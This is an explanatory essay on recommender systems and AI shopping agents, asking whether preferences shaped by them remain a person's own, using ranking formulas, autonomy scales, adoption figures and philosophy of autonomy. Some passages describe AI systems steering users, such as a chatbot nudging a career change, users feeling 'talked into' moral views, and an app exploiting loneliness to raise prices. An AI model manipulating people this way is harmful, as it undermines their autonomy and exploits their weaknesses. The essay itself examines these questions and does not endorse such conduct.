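# Delegating choices to AI recommenders and whether a person's preferences remain their own

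## What do AI systems now choose for people?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as videos, products or dating profiles. An AI agent carries out whole tasks, such as searching shops, sending messages or paying, for a person called its principal. Both make part of a choice that the person could have made alone. Letting another party do this is called delegation, and people did it long before computers. Étienne Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical study of recommender systems, describes how people eat at well-rated restaurants, study at well-ranked institutions and pick careers because a friend thinks they would flourish in them. Brown finds this mostly reasonable.

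A feed chooses what a person sees next all evening, far more often than a friend recommends a film. It bases its choices on records of what she did before, and her response to each choice is added to those records. The software may come to considerably shape her preferences, meaning the way she ranks her options. Philosophers disagree about whether those preferences are then still hers, partly because they disagree about what makes any preference one's own.

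Noreen, an invented example, is 41 and fits glasses at an optician's. She faces four choices. She needs a laptop for about $700, and her AI agent could buy it. Most evenings she has an hour and a half to watch something, and for weeks she has meant to watch a long documentary about the Dust Bowl, but she usually ends up watching short clips of strangers quarrelling. A dating app has put a dozen men at the top of her screen, and she could have a chatbot write the first message to one of them. After months of talking to the same chatbot about work, she has warmed to its suggestion that she retrain as a school science teacher, an idea she cannot remember having had before.

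### How a recommender system fills a screen

Platforms keep their algorithms private, but the general design is known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes it in four stages, drawing on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

In moderation, automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them to be ranked lower later. This typically happens once for all users, whereas the other three stages are personalized.

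Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool to about 500 items that might interest the user. The pool may contain millions of items (sometimes billions, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025)). On platforms where people follow one another, the candidates are mostly new posts from accounts the user follows. Netflix users don't follow one another, so Netflix selects candidates with a smaller, less accurate version of its ranking model that needs less computation.

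In ranking, the system gives each candidate a score for the value of showing it to this user at this moment. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, since the top ten items may all be about the same dispute. Instagram, for instance, penalises successive posts from one author. The user sees the top of the adjusted list, often mixed with advertisements that a separate recommender has picked.

So Noreen's documentary can reach her feed only if it gets through a filter she never sees. The few dozen items that get through are her option set, the alternatives she chooses from.

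The number assigned in the ranking stage comes from a formula. Brown quotes a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the post if it appears on her screen, and dwell time is how long she is predicted to look at it. Models make these predictions from past clicks, comments and viewing times, which are called behavioural signals. Brown explains that, roughly, the models estimate how similar users engaged with similar posts. The three negative terms instead estimate whether the post belongs to an unwanted category, regardless of who is viewing it.

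Suppose two posts reach the ranking stage for Noreen. One is a restorer's video about rebuilding a cello. The other is a clip of two neighbours arguing over a fence, with a title that hides the outcome. The probabilities below are invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

| Term | Weight | Cello: prediction | Cello: points | Fence: prediction | Fence: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | +1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
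| Comment | +3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share | +10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Dwell time | +4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.8 | 3.20 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.15 | −1.50 |
| Total | | | 2.07 | | 2.18 |

Noreen is twice as likely to press "like" on the cello video, but the fence video still ranks first because most of the points come from dwell time. If the platform lowered the weight on dwell time from 4 to 3, the cello video would win by 1.57 to 1.38, even though nothing about Noreen had changed. Real platforms also decide how to weight such signals. Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube prioritises watch time, TikTok prioritises retention and time spent in the app, and Facebook's News Feed personalises the weights for each user. Real formulas have many more terms than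 this one, which has no term for whether Noreen would, on reflection, be glad to have watched the fence video.

### From filtering to acting alone

A feed filters and ranks, but other systems take over more of the choice. When Noreen shops for a laptop, software can filter out every machine above $700, rank the rest, or suggest a single model. It can also draft the order, including the delivery address, place the order once she approves it, or buy the laptop without checking with her again. She still compares machines if the software only filters or ranks them. If it suggests a model or drafts an order, she judges a proposal instead, and if it buys without checking with her, she receives the laptop without reviewing the order.

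Engineers have long used graded scales of this kind. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, the framework adopts a scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang present in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which is based on the role left to the user. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement, and treat it as separate from the agent's capability. To illustrate the difference, they describe five ways the same agent, with the same tools, could handle a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

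1. As an *operator*, the user plans the work and the agent helps on demand, with search queries, summaries or code.
2. As a *collaborator*, she edits the agent's draft plan and keeps some of the tasks for herself. She can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. As a *consultant*, she gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no means of taking control.
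4. As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when something blocks it: a failure, a missing password, or a consequential action that needs her signature.
5. As an *observer*, she can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off-switch.

The distinction between consultant and approver matters most for whether a user's preferences remain her own. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with the format of a report. An agent may ask a consultant what she needs from the report, but with an approver it has already settled on a casual document with bullet points and asks only for her approval. If she refuses, it offers alternatives. An agent helping Noreen buy a laptop would ask "What will you use the laptop for?" if she were a consultant and "This one, $649. Confirm?" if she were an approver. How much she is still choosing in the second case is disputed.

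Feeds are hard to place on this scale, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. Noreen requests nothing when she opens a video app, and the app ranks the videos before she looks at the screen.

### What is in use in late 2026

Shopping is the best-measured case. In an October poll that Morning Consult ran for Visa, 54% of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle payments for them (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Visa is building payment systems for agents, which gives it an interest in the results but little reason to understate trust. The analyst Andrew Lipsman told Marketplace that most shoppers use AI to find products and track deals, then click "buy" themselves (*AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works*, 2026).

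AI agents that can pay are new. Meta's agent, Muse, passed 10 million active users in November, according to Enter.co's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in the United States on 13 November for a limited group of subscribers, according to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. Before each transaction, the user checks the products, the amount and the card, then confirms with her face or a fingerprint, which makes her an approver in Feng's sense. Walmart has announced profiles for agents that also require approval by default, but a customer can instead let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, which makes her close to an observer for purchases below that limit.

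AI agents handle little of people's spending so far. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that agents placed about $20 million of orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. However, Link carries only part of Stripe's agent purchases, and the consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide (iProUP, *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday*, 2026).

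Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, forecast a far larger figure, with AI and agents influencing $75.8 billion of the week's $357 billion in online sales, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. "Influence" is a vague term, and the forecast comes from a vendor. But influence is the more relevant measure here, because a shopper who places the order herself may have chosen only from options an assistant gave her, and there can be very few of them. The advertising group Dentsu gave Muse and OpenAI's agent a credit card and shopping missions, and Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* reports that Muse considered only one brand in eight of the ten cases where the instructions named none. The test covered only two agents and 22 orders, so its results are at most suggestive.

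The agents also don't reliably find out what the shopper wants. Visa sent 22 of them to buy a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents never asked obvious questions, such as whether the TV had to work for games. People seem to take this into account. American Express found that 52% of Americans would accept an agent buying cheap goods such as groceries, while 15% would accept it for electronics and appliances, which include Noreen's laptop, according to Infobae's *Los asistentes de IA que pagan por el usuario* (2026).

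People began leaving media choices to recommender systems years ago, without being asked to confirm it. Brown lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Spotify, Netflix and Tinder among the apps that rely on these systems, and he puts their daily users in the billions. On a dating app, people still say yes or no to each profile they see, but the software strongly influences which profiles appear and in what order, and users can't judge profiles they never reach.

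For careers the evidence is indirect. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, cite an analysis of ChatGPT use in which more than 70% of conversations were unrelated to work and practical guidance was among the main uses, but this does not separate career decisions from requests such as recipes. Their own survey asked 289 American adults how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them entirely, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Travel averaged 2.40, workplace and professional tasks 1.96, and mental health and emotional support 1.51. Respondents chose 4 in 15% of cases and 0 in 16%. Wheeler and colleagues stress that people often want to keep oversight or the final say, but only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly reserved review or a veto, while 48% asked the AI to do the task itself. All the respondents had used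 AI before, and most thought they knew a fair amount about it, so the general public may be warier.

### Preferences, values and the self

A preference is a ranking of options, and it can differ from both what a person does and what she says. Noreen prefers the documentary to the quarrels but watches the quarrels. A choice is the act of settling on one option, as when she taps the next clip. A value is something a person holds to be important in her life. Noreen values being of use to young people, whatever job she ends up in. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as Noreen's desire to stop wanting another clip.

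A person's autonomy is the capacity to direct their own life. Feng and colleagues instead grade the autonomy of the AI agent, and increasing that may reduce the person's. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) takes the two usual conditions for autonomy from medical ethics, liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity for intentional action). Noreen is autonomous about teaching if she can look into it, weigh it and turn it down without anyone steering her decision.

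Authenticity is the match between a person's choices or preferences and values that are truly her own. If Noreen retrains because she cares about young people, the choice is authentic. If she retrains because the chatbot kept bringing it up, that is less clear. Authenticity overlaps with freedom from control, but a person can have one without the other. Noreen might accept a manager's job freely and with full information, but only because her family expects it. Or her sister might, without asking, put on exactly the film Noreen loves.

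Accounts differ on what makes a value one's own. Brown uses two dimensions of authenticity. The first is self-understanding, since a person can hardly live by desires she has not recognised. The second, which he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is whether what a person wants matches what she wants to want.

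## Is a preference one's own if the person endorses it on reflection?

Noreen spends her evenings watching clips of strangers quarrelling, but wishes she wanted to watch documentaries instead. Many philosophers would take the wish as the better guide to what she prefers. On their view, a preference is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. Philosophers call such accounts procedural because the test depends on how a person relates to her desires, not on what she desires. A man who has thought it over and is happy to watch quarrels every night passes as easily as one who has settled on Bach.

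### Frankfurt's addicts

The best-known procedural account comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves her to act, and a second-order volition as a second-order desire that a particular desire be her will. Not every second-order desire is a second-order volition, because someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving, so as to understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug and might even make sure that he can't.

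Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical craving and always give in to it. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with refraining. Frankfurt argues that this makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws him from the craving, so he can sensibly say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt denies that his will is free, because he would take the drug even if he wanted to refrain, but argues that he still takes it freely because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on.

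Noreen resembles the unwilling addict, except that she can put the phone down. A colleague who has watched clips every lunch break for a year, and never wondered whether he wanted to, would be a wanton about that habit. Frankfurt allows that adults can be wanton some of the time. Forming second-order volitions and acting on them requires little soul-searching, and he notes that some people are naturally kind when they want to be kind. These volitions needn't be high-minded, and a person may form them capriciously.

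Frankfurt does ask for more than a match between what a person does and what she endorses. Suppose the platform gives less weight to dwell time and Noreen's screen fills with documentaries. She now spends the evening as she wished to, but only because an engineer changed a number. Frankfurt holds that a person exercises free will by bringing about the match herself, and that someone who realises it came about by luck will feel that something is missing. Noreen's preference for the documentary is hers whether she or the engineer brought about the match, but that doesn't settle whether she controls how she spends her evening.

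### Why stop at desires about desires?

Suppose Noreen picked up her wish to prefer better television from a sister who is snobbish about it, and Noreen would rather not care what her sister thinks. She now has a desire about her second-order desire, and it seems she could have a desire about that one too. If each desire needs endorsement from a higher one, the series of endorsements never ends.

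Frankfurt recognises that a person could keep asking whether she endorses each higher-order desire. He writes that common sense and fatigue usually stop people from doing this, but that a person can also stop for a good reason. When she commits herself decisively to one of her desires, she has decided that no further question remains to be asked. The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Autonomy, ethical* describes a similar defence, in which the decision to stop is not arbitrary if the person judges that more reflection would only confirm it. In the same way, people stop checking a restaurant bill when they expect another check to give the same total.

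Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, finds the reply unconvincing. He argues that a second-order desire is itself just a desire, so introducing one only adds another desire to the conflict. It doesn't explain why that desire should have a special claim to be the person's own, since she could also be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. And if her decisive commitment settles the matter, she could commit herself directly to a course of action without needing desires about desires.

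Watson's alternative separates wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without thinking that this would be good in any way. Watson calls everything that moves a person to act her motivational system. Her valuational system is the set of considerations that she combines with her factual beliefs to judge what is best to do. She acts freely to the extent that the two systems agree. She can reject some of her values only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint from which to judge, so reflection does not require ever higher levels of endorsement.

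The two accounts agree about the clips, which Noreen neither endorses nor values, but they differ about teaching. Before the chatbot brought it up, Noreen had no desire to teach that she could endorse or reject. Watson points out that people often come to value things they had never wanted. They ask what is most worth doing, and the desire and the wish to act on it follow from the answer. This describes a career decision better than Frankfurt's account, in which a person sorts through desires she already has.

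Watson acknowledges a weak point in his account, which is that some desires colour a person's judgment for as long as they last. Noreen might sincerely say at eleven at night that the next quarrel is worth watching, then regret it at breakfast. So Watson ties a person's values to what she would say in a cool moment, without deceiving herself, about what makes a life good. He adds that desires of this kind make it hard to identify a person's values at all. He also does not count every moral-sounding attitude as a value. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying married, and Watson treats that recoil as a leftover of her upbringing.

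The philosopher Gerald Dworkin treats autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's own desires, and he requires that this reflection have "procedural independence". According to the *Routledge Encyclopedia*, this means that manipulation, coercion, psychological disturbance and unacceptable social conditioning must not interfere with it. The entry adds that such a theory must spell these conditions out. This is difficult because almost all reflection involves some social conditioning, so the theory has to distinguish the unacceptable kind from the harmless kind. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats Frankfurt's and Dworkin's approaches as two different ways of answering the regress.

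### Brown's argument about feeds

Brown applies Frankfurt's account to social media. In outline, he argues as follows.

1. People are more authentic, in one important respect, when they act on desires that they endorse on reflection.
2. Feeds choose items mainly on the basis of behavioural signals.
3. Behaviour is a poor guide to which of their desires people endorse.
4. A feed that relies on such signals therefore cannot track what its users endorse, and it goes on showing them things that they watch but disavow.
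5. So feeds make people less authentic, and they do this by design.

The claim that an observer can't infer people's preferences from their choices alone goes back to the economist Amartya Sen in the 1970s. Brown gives the example of a smoker lighting a cigarette. He may be enjoying a reward he thinks he has earned, or he may be ashamed of having bought another pack, and both look the same from outside. Sen concluded that an observer also needs other sources, including introspection and discussion.

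Brown then imagines scrolling past one video, x, and stopping for twelve seconds at another, y. He lists six things this might mean. The right-hand column below shows what the user would presumably want next.

| What the twelve seconds meant | What the user would want next |
|---|---|
| She generally enjoys videos like y | More like y |
| It caught her eye, and on reflection she has no preference between the two kinds | Either kind |
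| It caught her eye, but she thinks such videos a waste of time and would rather see the other kind | More like x |
| It caught her eye, but she thinks both kinds a waste of time | Something else entirely |
| She wasn't watching, because her spouse was talking to her | Impossible to tell |
| She was hate-watching | Nothing like y |

In every row, the recorded signal is twelve seconds and she is likely to get more videos like y. That suits her in the first case and does no harm in the second, but in the others it may well be a mistake.

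Some of these mistakes should become less common with more viewing data. Spouses interrupt videos of every kind, so over a thousand views the interruptions should roughly cancel out, and a hate-watcher's comments may reveal her dislike. But a user who reliably watches videos that catch her attention, and reliably regrets it, can leave the same viewing record as a fan. More data would improve predictions of what she will watch next without bringing them any closer to what she endorses. Brown's argument depends mostly on users like this, including Noreen.

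A feed can also fail to track what people endorse without pulling them away from it. If it ignored Noreen's second thoughts, it might still, by luck, often show her things she endorses. It would steadily pull people away only if the things that hold attention tended to be things they disavow. Brown gives some reasons to expect this. Video makers design their videos to catch the eye, and the time a person spends on a flashy clip doesn't reflect a considered decision. He also quotes the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar, who point out that someone may be susceptible to headlines about how a 1990s star looks now and still prefer not to be. These examples are plausible, but they don't show how often people watch things they disavow, or which people do.

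Platforms correct for some of this, and Brown accepts that none of them ranks by engagement alone. But they apply the same penalties to every viewer, such as those for clickbait. A clip of a quarrel with an honest title would lose few points for clickbait, however much Noreen regretted watching it.

### Evidence from screen-time limits

If people use their phones more than they endorse, some of them should be willing to limit their own use. Brown reports an experiment that tested this, published by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in 2022 as *Digital Addiction*. Participants could set smartphone time limits that they could not easily override, though they had no incentive to set them. In the final weeks, 78% were still using limits that restricted their screen time. Over the 12 weeks, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Allcott and colleagues conclude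 that people consume more digital media than they would have chosen in advance.

This is good evidence for a gap between what people do and what they want themselves to do. A person who sets a binding limit on herself and keeps it for weeks is acting on something very like a second-order volition. But a cut of 22 minutes, or 16%, implies that people started at about two and a quarter hours a day and kept most of that time. They may regret some of the remaining time but have failed to limit it. They may be content with much of it, though, which would be hard to reconcile with the view of users as unwilling addicts.

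The experiment is weaker evidence about recommender systems in particular, because it measured minutes, and a person can waste an evening on her phone with messages from friends or a game that has no ranked feed. To blame the ranking, we would also need to know whether people regret the particular items it showed them. A limit set in advance reflects a person's earlier judgment. Allcott and colleagues treat that judgment as the better guide, and Watson's cool moment gives a reason to agree, but sometimes people exceed the limit because they have found something good to watch.

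### Asking people what they want

If behaviour is the wrong evidence, the obvious remedy is to ask the user. Brown thinks a recommender built for authenticity could hardly avoid doing so. The mildest version is a survey whose answers feed into the ranking. In the worked example from the first section, the fence clip beat the cello video by 2.18 to 2.07. Suppose the platform adds a term for the predicted probability that Noreen, if asked, would say she was glad to have seen the item, and that the predictions are 0.8 for the cello and 0.3 for the fence. With a weight of 1 on this term, the cello video wins by 2.87 to 2.48. With a weight of 0.1, the fence clip still wins, by 2.21 to 2.15. The survey therefore changes which item ranks first only if the platform gives the answers enough weight, which Brown lists among the conditions for surveys to work. He adds that platforms would have to ask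 the right questions and users would have to answer them.

Other proposals take more of the ranking away from the platform. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has argued for "middleware", independent services that users plug into their accounts. A non-profit coalition of universities, for instance, could vouch for a user's news sources in place of the platform's algorithm. A conversational recommender would let Noreen type that she wants fewer quarrels and something long on Thursdays, and then discuss the results. Schuster and Lazar go furthest, favouring assistants built on large language models that would act as a "digital content sommelier or attention guardian". Such an assistant could run in the operating system, find out what sort of experience a person wants and bring her matching content, so she would never need to open the social media app. This comes closest to what Sen said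 was missing, since the evidence would include introspection and discussion. It would also remove one reason for the mismatch, because the assistant would not have to rank by engagement.

People may not bother to use such tools, however. Brown cites Jonathan Stray and colleagues, who found in 2022 that many users see no value in the controls that platforms already offer, so passive viewing remains the default. Brown replies that this finding covers only existing controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind, not middleware or assistants. That is fair, but for now supporters of these more ambitious tools can only hope that people will use them.

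The low use of controls contrasts with the 78% who kept their screen-time limits, and effort may explain the difference. People set a limit once, in advance, but have to press a "fewer like this" button repeatedly while watching. If so, a platform that wanted to know what people endorse would do better to ask them when they are not watching than between clips. Watson's point about cool moments also supports this.

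Honest answers have limits too. Frankfurt warns that people can be as conflicted and self-deceived about their second-order desires as about ordinary ones. Noreen may tell a survey that she wants documentaries because she thinks a serious person would say so. Asking about a preference may also create it. Brown describes a lawyer who took up law to please her parents. She begins to think it over only when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer, and she comes to want to be a painter. Brown sees nothing wrong in this, since people partly make themselves by answering such questions. But the company behind an assistant might earn money from the answer, while the colleague presumably doesn't.

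### Endorsement that the system produced

Suppose the software changes what Noreen endorses. For months her feed includes cheerful posts arguing that guilt about screen time is snobbery, and she gradually comes to agree. She watches as many quarrels as before but no longer minds. She has become a willing addict, yet she is now more authentic if authenticity is measured by how well her actions match what she endorses.

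Frankfurt partly accepts this result. In a footnote, he imagines that someone else has deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He says both may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick two switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on. That settles who can be blamed, but many people will still doubt that the addict's contentment is his own. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, notes that someone whose preferences come from brainwashing may be quite happy with them, though they don't reflect her in any deep sense. Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence would rule out such cases, but only by considering how she came to endorse her preferences, which is a question about their history.

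Garnett (2011), in *Taking the self out of self-rule*, objects to the procedural account on different grounds. Many theorists assume that a person rules herself only when her "deep" or authentic self is in charge. Frankfurt locates that self in her higher-order preferences, and Watson locates it in her values. Garnett thinks the term "self-rule" has misled them. An envelope is self-adhesive if any part of it sticks to any other part, and neither part has to be its true self. In the same way, a person ruled by a craving is still ruled by a part of herself. He proposes instead that a person rules herself when no other agent rules her. On this view the trouble with Noreen's evenings, if there is any, is that the platform may be running them, and her regrets matter much less. Garnett doesn't deny that people have deep selves, so his argument is compatible with the idea that endorsed preferences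 are more truly a person's own. It challenges the further step from that idea to self-government.

### Reasons before endorsement

Knutzen argues that autonomy is a matter of responding to genuine reasons and values. He treats authenticity as secondary, so he thinks it is a mistake to start by searching for preferences that are truly one's own. He discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Hill in which a wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and forms few interests of her own, and is glad and proud to do so. She endorses her life, so on Dworkin's view she can count as autonomous. Anyone who thinks something has still gone wrong needs a test other than endorsement.

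One useful way to test whether Noreen's plan to teach is her own is to ask whether reasons could change it. She might lose enthusiasm if she learned that newly qualified teachers earn less than she does now, or if she had a miserable week helping in a classroom. If so, her preference is tied to facts about teaching, whoever first suggested it. If she would carry on regardless because months of conversation have made the idea feel like hers, her endorsement is sincere but weak evidence that the preference is her own.

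The obvious worry is who decides which reasons are genuine. A company could use an account like this to justify steering people towards whatever its staff think worthwhile, and Noreen's protest that she doesn't want it would carry less weight than it does on Frankfurt's account. Knutzen responds to the charge that views like his are illiberal by arguing that, properly understood, they need not be. Another difficulty is that many choices are little more than matters of taste. Nobody makes a mistake by preferring to watch a quarrel over a fence rather than the rebuilding of a cello. If Noreen's feed is wrong to show her the quarrel, the main reason is that she herself would rather watch something else.

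## Does it matter how a preference was formed?

Two people can want the same thing, endorse wanting it and give the same reasons, even though one came to want it in the ordinary course of her life and the other wants it because someone manipulated her. Philosophers who hold historical accounts of autonomy think this difference matters. On their view, Noreen can't tell whether her wish to teach is her own just by examining it, however honestly, because the answer depends partly on what happened in the months before she formed it.

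### Ann, Beth and the dean

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, and Killmister retells it in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work, puts in long hours and has no outside interests. Her colleague Beth values a rounded life and limits the time she gives to philosophy. The dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly has Beth's brain altered to give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and just as gladly. If we judged whether their values are their own only by what is going on in their heads, we would have to reach the same conclusion about both women, yet Beth's devotion seems to be the dean's doing.

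Mele's diagnosis is that Beth's new values are "compelled*". The asterisk distinguishes his term from ordinary compulsion, which people can arrange for themselves, as Odysseus did when his crew kept him aboard while they sailed past the sirens. A value or desire is compelled* if it meets four conditions:

1. An external force produced it, and the person's own powers of reflection and judgment did not.
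2. She can't get rid of it or weaken it, short of some radical change in her circumstances.
3. She did not arrange the process herself.
4. She has no other values that would support endorsing it, and had none before, apart from any that are themselves compelled*.

Suppose Beth had always wished that she could lose herself in her work. The dean would still have seriously wronged her, but because her new devotion would rest on something she already valued, it would not be compelled* under the last condition.

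Frankfurt rejected this approach. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as holding that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, its origin makes no difference to his responsibility for acting on it. Frankfurt adds that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind to be genuinely his. Mele replies with the story of an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind. Overnight, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and she acts on them the next morning. By Frankfurt's added requirement, her new desires would not be her own if they clashed with sympathies she still had, but the requirement doesn't rule them out if the manipulators replaced all her values. A thorough manipulator would then leave his victim with a better claim to own her desires than a careless one would, which is hard to believe.

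For a preference to be a person's own, Mele requires only that it not have a certain kind of past. To support this, he imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs and values that she can shed at will. If such a being is possible, he sees no reason why her values couldn't be her own. So a person who suddenly starts to like cello music doesn't have to explain why before calling the preference her own.

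### Would she disown it if she knew?

John Christman, who also defends a historical account, gives more weight to the person's own reaction. Under his original conditions, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

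Later, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks instead whether a person would feel deeply alienated from a desire on learning how it arose. He imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because somebody kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow the revolutionary cause on discovering this, her autonomy is in doubt. For Christman, a person alienated from a trait feels bad about it, is less than fully moved by it, experiences it as an outside constraint, and wants to reject it and resist its effects.

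A trait fails Christman's test only if the person would be alienated from the trait itself, not just from the events that produced it. He might think his own upbringing too restrictive, for example, and still accept the character it gave him. He also doesn't require wholehearted approval. A woman who regrets her weakness for gossip but wryly regards it as part of who she is still passes. People who never reflect on their traits don't pass automatically, because the test is how they would react if they did.

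The reflection must also be free of factors that fix its result in advance, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves little room for questions. Killmister thinks this part of the account needs more work. She describes Meredith, whose older partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. Meredith thinks it over and decides to have surgery. She may have absorbed certain ideas about female beauty so fully that she would also approve of the upbringing that taught them to her, and so would feel no alienation on learning where her wish came from.

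Many critics think this refutes Christman, but Killmister disagrees because she thinks they assume that an untouched self lies beneath Meredith's upbringing. If Meredith has weighed the ideas she was raised with against her other values and made them part of her outlook, she has no truer self that could object to them. However, Christman lists manipulation among the factors that spoil reflection without explaining what counts as manipulation, so it remains unclear what else we would need to know about Meredith.

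Christman acknowledges that reflection can also mislead a person into rejecting a desire that is her own. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is married to Arabella and in love with his cousin Sue. Whenever he reflects, his Christian upbringing leads him to call this love a cousin's concern, although his jealousy and cold sweats suggest otherwise. He is alienated from the feeling that is most his own. A person's horror at where a desire came from is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the desire isn't hers.

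*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tries to find such reactions in real conversations with AI models. It includes instructions for distinguishing distorted values from values that a user has genuinely refined. Signs of distortion include a user who later describes feeling "talked into" a moral position by the AI, or who adopts its moral framing wholesale and then rejects it. The user must also connect her discomfort to the AI, so someone who credits her therapist with changing her mind doesn't count. These are sensible precautions against false alarms, but they identify only people who have noticed the influence and mentioned it, so Christman's revolutionary wouldn't count until her memory came back.

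### Grapes out of reach

A preference can also have a suspect history when nobody has deliberately shaped it. In the fable, a hungry fox sees ripe grapes that he can't reach and declares them too green to eat. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name, Jon Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because they have adjusted to what is possible. He raises the example as a problem for utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But the only reason he doesn't want them is that he is sure he can't have them, so his preference is an odd justification for keeping them from him.

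Some people deliberately adapt their preferences to what they can get. Stoics and Buddhists, for example, train themselves to want less, which Elster calls character planning. The fox, by contrast, doesn't plan or notice the change in his preferences. In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Luc Bovens draws the distinction differently, arguing that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. Someone who has trained himself out of wanting grapes should stop wanting similar fruit too, whereas the fox would presumably still want ripe grapes on a lower branch.

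Dating apps may lead people to stop wanting what they can't get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose Noreen, who sings in a choir, has always hoped to meet a man who sings, but the app shows her none. After two months she says that she never cared much about music in a man. If she has decided that the requirement was silly, she has done a little character planning, deliberately changing what she wants. If her hope faded only because the app showed her no singers, her preference reflects the options she was given, and the app can't justify its selection by pointing out that she is happy with it.

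### Which influences disqualify a preference?

Historical accounts face the same problem as Dworkin's procedural independence, because parents, friends and advertisers influence everybody's preferences. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requiring desires to be free of all such influence would implausibly mean that nobody is autonomous. Christman, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), holds that under any theory, most healthy adults must qualify as autonomous in the basic sense of being responsible, independent and able to speak for themselves, even if few reach the ideal of complete freedom from manipulation.

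The difficulty is worse if, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argues, people often construct a preference when asked for it instead of recalling one they already had. He and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first but put a higher price on the second. It's hard to say which answer showed their real preference. The dean overwrote Beth's settled values, but Noreen may never have thought about how much a laptop weighs. If an agent lists weight first and she starts to care about it, the list has helped create her preference without distorting an earlier one.

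A historical account therefore has to say which influences disqualify a preference. One answer is hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This covers an app that detects when Noreen is lonely and raises the price of a subscription that evening. It excludes a friend who openly says that Noreen would make a good teacher. But hidden influence is too narrow a test, because it misses a cult that is open about its methods and the fox, who deceives himself without any manipulator.

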